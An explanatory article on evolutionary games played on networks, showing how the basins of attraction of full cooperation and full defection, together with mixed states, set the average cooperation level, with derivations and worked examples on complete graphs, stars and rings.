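# How the basins of attraction of full cooperation and full defection set the level of cooperation in games on networks

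## What are the game, the network and the basins?

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which strategies spread or die out according to their payoffs. Biologists took it up in the 1970s to describe animal behaviour without assuming that animals reason. Economists, sociologists and physicists have since applied the same models to people who copy whoever seems to be doing well. In the oldest models, everyone meets everyone. In games on networks, each player instead has a fixed set of neighbours, plays only with them, and from time to time revises its strategy after looking at nearby payoffs. Researchers usually ask how much cooperation survives.

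The same game can produce very different levels of cooperation on different networks, and which network has the most can depend on how players revise their strategies. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014) simulated one cooperation game among 1,024 players on four kinds of network, all with the same number of links. Under one revision rule, networks with a few very well-connected players kept the most cooperation. Under another, those networks ended with almost none, while randomly wired networks kept a good deal. They attribute this partly to the effect of starting states. On the networks with well-connected players, the second rule drove the population towards either full cooperation or full defection, and more starting states led to full defection when the payoff for defecting was very high. Average cooperation over many runs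 therefore depended largely on how many starts led to each extreme.

### Four games from one payoff table

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Two cooperators each earn the reward R, and two defectors each earn the punishment P. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. R is greater than P, and most authors set R = 1 and P = 0 and vary T and S. The order of the four payoffs determines which game the players are playing.

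| Game | Payoff order | Reason to defect | Result if everyone plays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | none | full cooperation |
| Stag Hunt | R > T and P > S | fear that the partner will defect | full cooperation or full defection, depending on the start |
| Snowdrift (also Hawk-Dove) | T > R > S > P | gain from exploiting a cooperator | a mixture, the same from any mixed start |
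| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | both fear and gain | full defection |

The last column comes from the replicator dynamics, a standard equation in which a strategy's share of a very large population grows in proportion to its payoff advantage. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) used these results as the baseline for judging the effect of a network. The Stag Hunt is the only game whose baseline result depends on the initial fraction of cooperators. Cooperation takes over if that fraction is above a threshold determined by T and S, and dies out if it is below.

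A Prisoner's Dilemma has no such dividing line when everyone plays everyone, but a network can create one. *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) found that a population playing a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network with very unequal numbers of links behaves as if it were playing a coordination game like the Stag Hunt. Where everyone has the same number of links, cooperators and defectors coexist, as in Snowdrift.

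Many network studies, including that of Zhang and colleagues, use a simplified version with T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0, where b lies between 1 and 2, so that they have only one number to vary. In this weak Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating and defecting both earn nothing against a defector, so the only reason to defect is the gain from exploiting cooperators. Because S = 0, the game lies on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, found that a negative S is a stronger obstacle to cooperation than a T above 1. A network that sustains cooperation in the weak game may therefore fail to do so in a strict one, where S is negative.

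On a network each player plays all its neighbours and, in most models, adds up the payoffs. A player with many links can therefore earn more in total than a neighbour who earns more per game. If b = 1.5, for example, a cooperator with ten neighbours, five of them cooperators, earns 5, or 0.5 per game. A defector with four neighbours, two of them cooperators, earns 3, or 0.75 per game. Some models use the average payoff instead, which removes the advantage of having more links.

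### Networks

A player's degree is its number of neighbours. In a complete graph, every player is a neighbour of every other, so it represents a well-mixed population. On a ring, players are arranged in a circle and linked only to the nearest players on either side. A lattice is a regular grid, typically a square one on which each player has four neighbours, or eight counting diagonals. This choice also affects clustering, the probability that two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. Clustering is zero on the four-neighbour grid and 3/7 on the eight-neighbour grid.

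A random network links players by chance, which leaves few closed triangles but makes the path between any two players short. In a random regular network, every player still has the same degree. Small-world networks lie between ordered and random networks. The standard method, due to Watts and Strogatz, starts with a ring in which each player is linked to several nearby players, then moves a small share of the links to random places. According to Szabó and Fáth in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, moving little more than 1 percent of the links makes distances as short as in a random network while keeping most of the triangles. Zhang and colleagues moved 10 percent of the links for their small-world networks and all of them for their random networks.

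In a scale-free network, most players have few links and a few hubs have very many. In the usual model, by Barabási and Albert, the network grows one player at a time. Each newcomer links to a fixed number of existing players, chosen with probability proportional to their current degree, so early arrivals tend to become hubs. The number of players with a given degree is roughly proportional to the inverse cube of that degree, so there are about one-eighth as many players with twenty links as with ten.

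### Update rules

Under imitate-the-best, a player copies the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour's payoff exceeds its own. The rule is deterministic. *Evolutionary Games on Graphs and Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Epperlein, Siegmund and Stehlík, 2014) adds that a player keeps its strategy if a cooperator and a defector share the top payoff. Because a neighbour's payoff depends on that neighbour's own neighbours, a player's next strategy depends on the current strategies of everyone within two links.

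Proportional imitation looks at one neighbour, drawn at random. If that neighbour earned no more than the player did, the player changes nothing. Otherwise the player copies with probability

(neighbour's payoff − own payoff) / (k × [max(T, 1) − min(S, 0)]),

where k is the larger of the two degrees. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the example above, if the defector with payoff 3 draws the cooperator with payoff 5, it copies with probability 2 / (10 × 1.5), or about 0.13. On a very large complete graph this rule reproduces the replicator dynamics, and that is why Roca and colleagues treat it as the fair test of what a network does by itself.

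The Fermi rule also draws one random neighbour, but the player then copies with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [neighbour's payoff − own payoff])).

Here β is the intensity of selection. With β = 1, a player copies a neighbour who earned one point more 73 percent of the time, and a neighbour who earned one point less 27 percent of the time. Such mistakes become rare as β grows, and near β = 0 the player copies about half the time, whatever the neighbour earned.

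Two further rules come from biology and use fitness, a positive number that rises with payoff. In death-birth updating, a random player dies and one of its neighbours, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, fills the empty place with its offspring. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* notes that this rule can also describe learning, with a random player reconsidering its strategy and choosing among its neighbours' strategies, weighted by fitness. Birth-death updating reverses the order. A player is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring then replaces a neighbour, whatever that neighbour's payoff. *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) reports that network structure can favour cooperation under death-birth updating but never does under birth-death.

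How strongly payoff affects fitness is a separate parameter. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) takes a fitness of exp(δ × payoff) as its classical case and keeps δ very small, so payoffs only slightly bias an otherwise random process. Researchers call this weak selection, and many of the field's exact formulas hold only in this case.

The flip in the opening example came from another rule. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a player's neighbourhood includes the player itself. The player compares the average payoff of the cooperators in its neighbourhood with that of the defectors and adopts the strategy with the higher average. Payoffs accumulate over several rounds before they reset to zero. A model using any of these rules must also specify whether players revise their strategies all at once (synchronous updating) or one at a time.

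### States and basins

A state specifies whether each player cooperates or defects. N players have 2^N possible states, which is 1,024 for ten players and more than 10^308 for the 1,024 players in the opening example. On a complete graph, it is enough to know the fraction of cooperators, because all cooperators earn the same and so do all defectors. On other networks, two states with the same fraction can lead to different outcomes, depending on where the cooperators are.

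Under pure imitation, a population can never leave full cooperation or full defection, because no player has a neighbour with a different strategy to copy. Szabó and Fáth call such states absorbing. The two states are also absorbing under the replacement rules, as long as offspring inherit their parent's strategy exactly. The simulations in *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory* (2025), which use death-birth updating, run until the population reaches one of these two "frozen states". In a Prisoner's Dilemma, every member of a fully cooperating population would gain by defecting, but there is no defector to copy. If players instead worked out their own best replies, full cooperation would collapse at once. A small rate of random switching would also let the population leave either state.

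The basin of attraction of a final state is the set of starting states from which the population ends there. Under a deterministic rule with synchronous updating, each starting state leads to exactly one sequence of states. Because the number of states is finite, the population eventually stops changing or repeats a cycle. Every starting state therefore belongs to one basin, which may be that of an outcome other than full cooperation or full defection.

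With a random rule, the same starting state can lead to different final states, so the edge of a basin is not sharp. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) computes the probability of ending in full cooperation for a well-mixed Stag Hunt whose threshold fraction is about 0.49. With 1,000 players and many games between revisions, that probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 around the threshold, while with ten players it rises gradually.

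Basin size is the share of starting states that lie in a basin, and it is defined only once we specify how to draw those states. If a coin toss decides whether each of 1,024 players cooperates, about 95 percent of the starts will have between 47 and 53 percent cooperators. If the fraction of cooperators is instead drawn first, uniformly between 0 and 1, a start with 10 percent cooperators is as likely as one with 50 percent. In a well-mixed Stag Hunt with a threshold of 0.6, the basin size of full cooperation is practically zero by the first method and about 40 percent by the second. Both conventions are in use. Santos and colleagues begin every run with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors in random positions, whereas *Individual perception dynamics in drunk games* (2018) draws 1,000 starts uniformly over the fraction of cooperators and a second variable describing the players' perception,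 then counts the runs that converge on full cooperation.

### Stability, size and speed

Whether full cooperation withstands a single defector, how many initial states lead to it, and how long the population takes to reach it are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other two.

Epperlein and colleagues test stability by changing one player's strategy and checking whether the population returns to its earlier state. They also prove that on a complete graph with synchronous imitate-the-best, full cooperation and full defection can both fail this test and still have basins that together cover almost all states. For example, when ten players on a complete graph play Snowdrift with T = 1.4 and S = 0.5, a lone cooperator earns 4.5 and each defector earns 1.4, so everyone cooperates in the next step. A lone defector earns 12.6 and each cooperator earns 8.5, so everyone defects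 in the next step. Cooperators earn more than defectors when there are one to four cooperators, and less when there are five to nine. All 1,024 states therefore reach an extreme within one step, 386 of them full cooperation and 638 full defection. This result depends on the players updating at the same time. If they revise one at a time, they end up alternating between four and five cooperators.

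Conversely, a stable state can have a small basin. In a large well-mixed Stag Hunt with T = 0.5 and S = −0.05, a single cooperator cannot invade full defection, but the population reaches full cooperation from every start with more than about 9 percent cooperators. When there are several stable states, only mapping the starts shows which state the population reaches from each one. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) follows 45,451 evenly spaced starts in a group game without a network, for a population with three stable end states. All but one start led to one of these three states, and the exception was exactly at an unstable resting point.

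A population's early behaviour can differ from its final state. Epperlein and colleagues describe a network of 24 players with three neighbours each, on which a lone cooperator earns 2.64 and its neighbours earn 1.74, so cooperation spreads at first. Full defection looks unstable after the first step, but ten steps later everyone defects. *Evolutionary game theory* describes a well-mixed Snowdrift game with T = 1.8 and S = 0.2, in which a finite population always ends in full defection unless it starts very close to full cooperation. By the strict definition, nearly every start therefore lies in the basin of full defection. But when players meet many times between revisions, the time to reach full defection grows exponentially with the number of players, and in the meantime the population stays around 19 percent cooperators.

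For a population of any size, a simulation will show that mixture, and it is sensible to count it as a mixed state. In practice, a final state is the state a run has reached when the researcher stops it. Santos and colleagues discard 10,000 generations and average the next 1,000, while Zhang and colleagues discard 50,000 steps and also average 1,000. The cut-off can change results. Roca and colleagues reject the figures for random update rules in Christoph Hauert's earlier survey of these games because its runs were more than ten times too short to settle.

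## How do basin sizes turn into a cooperation level?

Every run of a simulation contributes one number to the average. A run that ends in full cooperation contributes 1, a run that ends in full defection contributes 0, and a run in a mixed state contributes the fraction of players who cooperate there. Averaging over the runs gives

cooperation level = share of runs ending in full cooperation + (share ending in mixed states × average cooperation in those states).

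The identity holds for every game, network and update rule, because it comes only from sorting runs by how they ended. Suppose that 20 percent of the runs on a network end in full cooperation, 70 percent in full defection and 10 percent in a mixed state where half the players cooperate. The cooperation level is then 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.25. If no runs had ended in a mixed state, the level would equal the basin size of full cooperation.

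If every run on a second network settles near 0.5, its cooperation level is about 0.5, twice that of the first network, even though no run reaches full cooperation. To match it, the first network would need another 25 percent of its runs to end in full cooperation instead of full defection.

The opening example, from Zhang and colleagues, shows this kind of contrast. At b = 1.9, the small-world and random networks were not drawn towards full cooperation or full defection as the scale-free networks were, and they kept cooperation fairly high as long as payoffs accumulated over many rounds. At b = 1.5, fewer starting states on the scale-free networks led to full defection, and these networks supported cooperation well. According to Zhang and colleagues, small-world and random networks can support more cooperation than scale-free networks when b is roughly between 1.6 and 2.0.

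An average of 0.5 can therefore come from a population that always ends half cooperative, or from one that ends in full cooperation half the time and full defection the other half. The standard deviation between runs is close to zero in the first case and 0.5, the largest possible, in the second. To distinguish the two cases, Zhang and colleagues plot the results of single runs beside the average.

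In a mixed state, some players may cooperate all the time and others only part of the time. In *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues simulated the weak Prisoner's Dilemma under proportional imitation and sorted the players in each run into those who always cooperate after an initial period, those who always defect, and those who keep switching. The cooperation level in a run is the share of permanent cooperators plus the share of switchers multiplied by the fraction of time they spend cooperating. If 30 percent always cooperate and another 40 percent switch and cooperate half the time, the level is 0.5.

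### The threshold in a well-mixed Stag Hunt

A large well-mixed population playing a Stag Hunt has no lasting mixed state, so its cooperation level depends only on how many runs start above the threshold fraction. The replicator equation gives that threshold in a few lines. Let x be the fraction of cooperators, with R = 1 and P = 0. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector otherwise, so its average payoff is x + (1 − x)S. A defector earns T from each cooperator and nothing from defectors, so its average payoff is xT. The equation is

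dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff).

As long as both strategies are present, x(1 − x) is positive, so the payoff difference alone determines whether cooperation grows or shrinks. That difference is

x + (1 − x)S − xT = S + x(1 − S − T).

In a Stag Hunt, S is negative and T is below 1. The difference therefore rises in a straight line from S, a negative number, at x = 0 to 1 − T, a positive number, at x = 1. It crosses zero at

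x = S / (S + T − 1).

Cooperators earn more than defectors only when their fraction of the population is above a threshold. With S = −0.5, this threshold is 0.45 for T = 0.4, 0.50 for T = 0.5 and 0.56 for T = 0.6. A larger T increases the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, so cooperators need a larger initial share of the population to earn more than defectors.

In Snowdrift, the same formula gives the mixture at which the population settles. The payoff difference falls as x rises, so the population moves towards that mixture from either side.

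The derivation assumes a very large population. In a small one, the threshold shifts noticeably because players do not play against themselves, so each cooperator has one fewer cooperative partner than a defector has. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2009) gives a formula for N players, which in this notation puts the threshold at (1 − NS) / (1 − S − T) cooperators. For S = −0.5 and T = 0.5, that is 6 out of 10 players, or 501 out of 1,000. Giving each player only a few neighbours also moves the threshold, often much further.

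### How the draw of starting states changes the result

Basin size depends on how researchers draw the starting states. With a threshold of 0.4, drawing the starting fraction of cooperators evenly between 0 and 1 gives a cooperation level of 0.6. Tossing a coin for each of 1,000 players instead gives a level of practically 1, because the number of cooperators averages 500 with a standard deviation of only about 16, so it almost never falls below the threshold of 400.

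A change in the game also affects the two methods differently. The table gives the threshold formula's results for 1,000 players with S = −0.5.

| T | Threshold fraction | Cooperation level, starting fraction drawn evenly | Cooperation level, coin toss for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.0002 |

As T rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the threshold moves smoothly and the evenly drawn level falls by 11 points. The coin-toss level falls from almost 1 to almost 0, because the threshold passes through the narrow band that contains nearly all coin-toss starts. The band is wider in small populations, so the fall is smaller there. With 100 players, the coin-toss level would go from 0.82 to 0.14. A sharp drop in a plot of cooperation against temptation can therefore come from a modest shift in the border between the basins.

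Many studies instead fix the starting fraction of cooperators and vary the game. Across all well-mixed Stag Hunts with S between −1 and 0 and T between 0 and 1, the threshold formula implies that cooperation wins in a quarter of the games when one third of the players start as cooperators, and in three quarters when two thirds do.

On a lattice, whether the starting fraction of cooperators affects the outcome depends on the update rule. Roca and colleagues tested this with 10,000 players who each had eight neighbours, starting from one third, one half and two thirds cooperators. The border between the Stag Hunts that end in full cooperation and those that end in full defection moved with the starting fraction under proportional imitation, but not under imitate-the-best. Under imitate-the-best, in games on the cooperative side of the border, a two-by-three block of cooperators grows until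 it fills the lattice, and a random start with one third cooperators contains about fourteen such blocks in each orientation. The starting number of cooperators is then a poor guide to the final state, because a handful in the right arrangement can have the same effect as several thousand.

The starting fraction can also affect mixed states. Poncela and colleagues varied it on networks of 4,000 players with four neighbours on average. On random networks with a high enough b, cooperation survived only when the starting fraction exceeded a threshold that depended on b, while on scale-free networks any starting fraction above zero was enough. In both cases the cooperation level stopped rising, or nearly so, well before the starting fraction reached 1. On the random networks the starting fraction did not affect the share of permanent cooperators, so its whole effect came from the players who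 kept switching.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found only a weak link between the starting fraction of cooperators and average cooperation, and used 0.5 in the rest of their simulations. That is reasonable for their rule at b = 1.9, the value they tested, but it would be a poor choice for a well-mixed Stag Hunt, where simulations from a single starting fraction show only which side of the threshold that fraction is on.

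### Estimating a basin by simulation

Nobody can try all the starting states of 1,000 players, so researchers sample them. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, describe the procedure for physical systems with several stable states, and it carries over directly to games:

1. Choose a probability distribution over starting states and draw N of them independently.
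2. Run each one until it is clear where it ends.
3. Count the M runs that reached the final state in question.
4. Take M/N as the estimate of its basin size.

If the true share is p, the standard error of this estimate from N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a share of 0.3 and 1,000 runs it is about 0.015, so the estimate will usually be within 0.03 of the truth. With 100 runs, the number Roca and colleagues used for each game, it is about 0.046. The formula does not include the number of players, so a network of a million players needs no more runs than one of a hundred, although each run takes longer.

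Small basins are harder to measure. If one start in a thousand leads to full cooperation, 1,000 runs have a 37 percent chance of missing that basin. A simulation in which cooperation never wins therefore shows that its basin is small under the chosen distribution of starts, but not that it is empty.

Starting points close to the border between basins cause a different problem, because a tiny error can send a run to the wrong side. Schultz and colleagues tested this on a driven pendulum whose basins have a border that is intricate at every scale. When they reduced the numerical precision, some individual starting points led to a different final state, but the estimated basin sizes mostly stayed within one standard error because errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled. The method failed on a mathematical example in which every neighbourhood of a basin contains pieces of the others,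 where changing the precision changed the estimates by up to 50 percent.

Step 2 requires deciding when a run has finished. One safeguard is to repeat the calculation with a longer run. For the group game with three stable end states and no network, *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* reports one repeat with a longer time horizon and another with half the time step. No classified starting point changed basin in either repeat.

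Network studies have another source of variation because researchers usually build the networks at random too. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 simulations on each of ten networks of every kind, so their 1,000 runs per kind sample 1,000 independent starting states but only ten networks. If the basin size of full cooperation varied between scale-free networks with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over ten networks would have a standard error of about 0.03, even with unlimited runs on each. Roca and colleagues avoid this by building a new random network for every run.

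### When chance decides the outcome

When updates are random, the same starting state can lead to different final states. This can happen in Boolean networks, the networks of on/off switches that biologists use to model genes. In *Concepts in Boolean network modeling*, Schwab, Kühlwein and colleagues (2020) explain that basins cannot overlap if all switches update together by fixed rules, but can if one randomly chosen switch updates at a time. The strong basin of a final state contains the starts that can end only there. The weak basin, as *Target Control of Asynchronous Boolean Networks* (2021) defines it, contains every start from which at least one path leads there. In that paper's example with three switches and eight states, one final state has a strong basin of two states and a weak basin of six. From the other four states in the weak basin, the outcome depends on the order in which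 the switches update.

How useful the distinction between strong and weak basins is for games depends on whether players can copy someone who earns less. In a well-mixed Stag Hunt under proportional imitation, they cannot, so only defectors switch above the threshold, only cooperators switch below it, and the strong and weak basins coincide. Under the Fermi rule, players can copy any neighbour, even one who earns less. On a connected network, a series of mistakes can then take the population from any mixed start to full cooperation or full defection. The strong basin of full cooperation therefore contains only that state, and its weak basin contains every state except full defection. These basins do not show which outcome is likely, so a probability has to replace them.

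For a well-mixed population in which one player at a time can switch, Altrock and Traulsen give the exact probability of reaching full cooperation from i cooperators. It depends only on the ratio, at each number of cooperators m, between the chance of losing one cooperator and the chance of gaining one:

probability = (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…rᵢ₋₁) / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…r_N₋₁).

Under the Fermi rule, the ratio r at m cooperators is exp(−β × [cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff]), as *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* derives. With ten players, S = −0.5, T = 0.5 and average payoffs, the threshold is six cooperators. Suppose five players start as cooperators. If payoffs have no influence (β = 0), every ratio is 1 and the probability of full cooperation is 5/10. It falls to 0.39 at β = 1 and 0.13 at β = 10. Starting from seven cooperators, it rises from 0.70 at β = 0 to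 0.87 at β = 10. As β grows further, the probability approaches 0 for starts below the threshold and 1 for starts above it, which matches the sharp basins of the replicator equation.

The basin size of full cooperation is now the average of these probabilities over the chosen distribution of starts. Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, show that estimating it takes no extra runs. One run from a randomly drawn start is still a single trial that succeeds or fails, and its chance of success is exactly this average. The four-step recipe and its standard error therefore still apply.

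Repeated runs from the same start are worthwhile when the aim is to map where the outcome is uncertain. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, did this for a game without a network, in which players help others according to their reputation. The 100 players are unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors or discriminators, who help only those with a good reputation. Okada and colleagues ran ten simulations from each of the 5,151 possible compositions of the population. Under one rule for judging reputations, the average probability of reaching a cooperative state was 76 percent, and the border of the basin lay at about 15 percent discriminators. Under another rule, the average was 33 percent and the border lay at about 40 percent.

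These averages weight every composition equally. If each player instead received one of the three strategies at random, most populations would start with about 33 percent discriminators. That is well above the first border and below the second, so the first figure would rise towards 100 percent and the second figure would fall.

### Mixed states that eventually end

The identity at the start of this section includes the share of runs that end in mixed states, but under many random update rules that share is zero if the runs are long enough. Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, simulated Snowdrift and the weak Prisoner's Dilemma on square lattices and scale-free networks under the Fermi rule with β = 10. All these populations eventually reach full cooperation or full defection. They do so quickly for some payoffs, but for others the cooperation level averaged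 over 1,000 runs first stays on a plateau for a very long time, and in larger populations the wait becomes astronomically long. On the lattice, the waiting time rises sharply at particular payoff values in both games. Cheng and colleagues list ten earlier studies that treated such a plateau as the stable level of cooperation.

Suppose a population in a mixed state has a one-in-a-million chance of falling into an extreme at each step, so the mixed state lasts a million steps on average. A researcher who discards 10,000 steps and averages the next 1,000 will see only about 1 percent of the runs reach an extreme, and will record the rest as mixed. In the invented example, the 10 percent of runs in mixed states added 0.05 to the cooperation level. If all of them later fell into full defection, the level would drop from 0.25 to 0.20. The level on the second network could change much more, because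 all of its 0.5 comes from mixed states.

The plateau is still a real property of the game. Cheng and colleagues calculate its height by altering the process slightly, so that whenever the population reaches full cooperation or full defection, they return it to its previous state. In a Snowdrift game with 36 players on a lattice, the long-run average cooperation level in the altered process matched the plateau in the original.

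How long cooperators and defectors coexist before one strategy takes over depends on the game and the network. In well-mixed populations, *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* finds that this time is short when each strategy can resist invasion by the other, as in the Stag Hunt, but grows exponentially with population size in Snowdrift. For Snowdrift on scale-free networks, *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2012) finds slower, "stretched exponential" growth, in which the exponent scales as the population size raised to a power less than one.

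Some runs look mixed only because they are slow to reach full cooperation or full defection. Near the border between the two in the Stag Hunt, clusters of cooperators can take a long time to spread over a lattice. Roca and colleagues allow 10,000 steps and, if a run has reached neither extreme, average the cooperation level over the last tenth. If a cluster were still growing then, the result would look like a mixed state even though the population was on its way to full cooperation.

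Lindner and Hellmann include the time limit in the definition of basin size. They stop each run at a random time whose average is a chosen horizon, such as 10,000 steps. The generalised basin size of a set of states is the probability that the population is in that set when the run stops. A mixed state that eventually breaks up has a large basin at short horizons and a vanishing one at very long horizons. Researchers can estimate all these values with the same recipe and the same standard error, and so report how the shares of full cooperation, full defection and mixed states change with the length of the run.

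## How large are the basins on the simplest networks?

Ten players have only 1,024 possible starting states, few enough to work out where each one leads. The table shows the results for a complete graph, a ring, and a star when they play a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with b between 1 and 2, add up their payoffs, and all revise at once by imitate-the-best. In the star, nine players (the leaves) each have a single link, to the tenth (the hub).

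| Network | Starts ending in full cooperation | Starts ending in full defection | Starts ending in a mixed state | Cooperation level, coin toss for each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1 | 1,023 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Star | 502 | 522 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ring | 1 | 668 | 355 | 0.14 |

### The complete graph and the star

On the complete graph with m cooperators, each cooperator earns m − 1, because it does not play itself, and each defector earns mb. Since mb is always larger than m − 1, defectors earn more than cooperators. Every player is a neighbor of every other, so a single defector is enough to make all the cooperators switch in the first step. Full cooperation survives only if nobody defects at the start.

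On the star, each leaf compares itself only with the hub, while the hub compares itself with all nine leaves. Suppose k leaves cooperate. If the hub defects, it earns kb and the cooperating leaves earn nothing, so they copy the hub and everyone defects one step later. If the hub cooperates, it earns k, each cooperating leaf earns 1 and each defecting leaf earns b. There are then two possibilities:

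- With two or more cooperating leaves, the hub earns more than any defecting leaf. The defecting leaves copy it, and everyone cooperates after one step.
- With one cooperating leaf or none, the defecting leaves earn more than the hub, so the hub switches to defection. Any leaf still cooperating follows it a step later.

The network therefore reaches full cooperation exactly when the hub and at least two leaves start as cooperators. The nine leaves have 512 possible arrangements, of which one has no cooperators and nine have a single cooperator, so the other 502 lead to full cooperation if the hub starts as a cooperator.

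At a higher temptation, the hub needs more cooperating leaves. For b between 2 and 3 it needs three, and the basin shrinks to 466 states (46 percent). For b between 3 and 4 it needs four, which leaves 382 states (37 percent). Within each interval the exact value of b makes no difference, because imitate-the-best depends only on who earns more.

In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperating hub also loses payoff on each defecting leaf. With k cooperating leaves it earns k + (9 − k)S, which has to exceed T. With T fixed at 1.5, the basin of full cooperation shrinks from 466 states at S = −0.1 to 382 at S = −0.4 and 130 (13 percent of all states) at S = −1, so lowering S alone can remove more than two-thirds of the basin.

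These shares assume that a coin toss decides whether each player starts as a cooperator. If the number of cooperators is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, with random positions, full cooperation has a basin size of 47 percent on the star and 9 percent on the complete graph. The 9 percent is the one-in-eleven chance of starting with ten cooperators. In larger stars with the same b, coin tosses almost always produce at least two cooperating leaves, so the basin size approaches one half, the probability that the hub starts as a cooperator.

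### The ring

On the ring, a cooperator earns 0, 1 or 2, and a defector earns 0, b or 2b. A defector next to a cooperator earns at least b, while that cooperator earns at most 1 because at least one of its neighbours defects. Defectors therefore never switch, so the number of cooperators never rises.

Cooperators can survive in a block of three or more. The cooperator at each end of the block has a defector on one side and another cooperator on the other. That other cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, more than the b earned by a defector whose far neighbour also defects. The end player therefore copies the cooperator and keeps cooperating. In a block of one or two, no cooperator earns 2, and the block disappears.

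A lone defector between two cooperators earns 2b, which is more than 2, so both its neighbours switch. This leaves three defectors in a row, the outer two earn b each, and defection stops spreading. A block of cooperators therefore survives if at least three members remain after it loses one at each end that borders a lone defector. Every starting arrangement settles within two steps.

Sorting the starts by the initial length of the surviving block gives 10 with a block of nine, 10 with eight, 20 with seven, 40 with six, 80 with five, 120 with four and 80 with three. The total is 360, but the five rotations of one pattern (three cooperators, two defectors, three cooperators, two defectors) are counted twice because both blocks survive. That leaves 355 starts that end in a mixed state, with four of the ten players still cooperating on average.

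The outcome here depends strongly on where the cooperators are placed. Of the 252 starts with exactly five cooperators, 80 end in a mixed state and 172 in full defection.

The average cooperation level on the ring is exactly 9/64, or about 0.14, for any ring of ten or more players. A player's next strategy depends on players up to two links away, and the ring settles in two steps, so each player's final strategy depends only on its own start and those of the four players on each side. The basins do change with size, even though the average does not. On a ring of ten, the 0.14 comes mostly from the 35 percent of starts that keep some cooperators. On a ring of 1,000, almost every start contains a block of cooperators that survives, and nearly every run ends with about 14 percent cooperators.

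The mixed states on the ring also depend on the update rule. Under proportional imitation, a cooperator at the end of a block compares itself with one random neighbour. It stays a cooperator if it draws the cooperator earning 2, and it may switch if it draws the defector. Because it never compares the two neighbours with each other, every block of cooperators eventually disappears, and all 1,023 starting states that contain a defector end in full defection. On the star, proportional imitation leaves the counts of 502 and 522 unchanged, because it can only slow down the switches described above.

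*On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) proves a theorem about rings where all players update at once by proportional imitation and each starts as a cooperator with a fixed probability. As the ring grows, the probability of full defection approaches 1 if T > 1 + S, and the probability of full cooperation approaches 1 if T < 1 + S. These conditions compare payoffs at the border between two long blocks, where the last cooperator earns 1 + S and the first defector earns T. On long rings, a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore almost always ends in full defection, while a Stag Hunt almost always ends in full cooperation exactly when its well-mixed threshold is below one half. The starting fraction of cooperators, which decides the outcome of a Stag Hunt when everyone plays everyone, does not affect this limit.

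### Withstanding one deviator

Epperlein and colleagues, whose stability test changes one player's strategy, give exact conditions for passing it on complete graphs with synchronous imitate-the-best. With R = 1, P = 0 and N players, these are:

| Game | Full defection recovers from one cooperator | Full cooperation recovers from one defector |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | always | never |
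| Snowdrift | if N < 1 + T/S | never |
| Stag Hunt | always | if N > 1 + (1 − S)/(1 − T) |
| Harmony (with T > S) | if N < 1 + T/S | if N > 1 + (1 − S)/(1 − T) |

Each condition comes from comparing two payoffs. A lone cooperator earns (N − 1)S and each defector earns T, so the cooperator switches to defection if (N − 1)S < T. A lone defector earns (N − 1)T and each cooperator earns N − 2 + S, so the defector switches to cooperation if (N − 1)T < N − 2 + S. In a Stag Hunt with S = −0.5, full cooperation recovers from one defector in populations of five or more if T = 0.5, but only in populations of 17 or more if T = 0.9.

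In a small population, cooperators can earn less than defectors even in Harmony, where cooperating earns more against any partner, because each cooperator has one fewer cooperative partner than each defector. With T = 0.9, S = 0.2 and five players, two cooperators earn 1.6 each and three defectors earn 1.8 each. Defectors earn more in every mixed state, so the basin of full cooperation contains only full cooperation itself, one of 32 states. Each player would earn more by cooperating, but imitators compare themselves with others and do not work out what they would earn by switching.

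Epperlein and colleagues prove that, on a network in which everyone has k neighbours, full defection recovers if kS < T and full cooperation recovers if k(1 − T) > 1 − S. The same conditions apply to a complete graph of k + 1 players, because a lone deviator and its neighbours earn the same in both cases. With T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, the conditions guarantee that full cooperation recovers on a lattice where everyone has four neighbours, but they don't guarantee it on a ring, where everyone has two.

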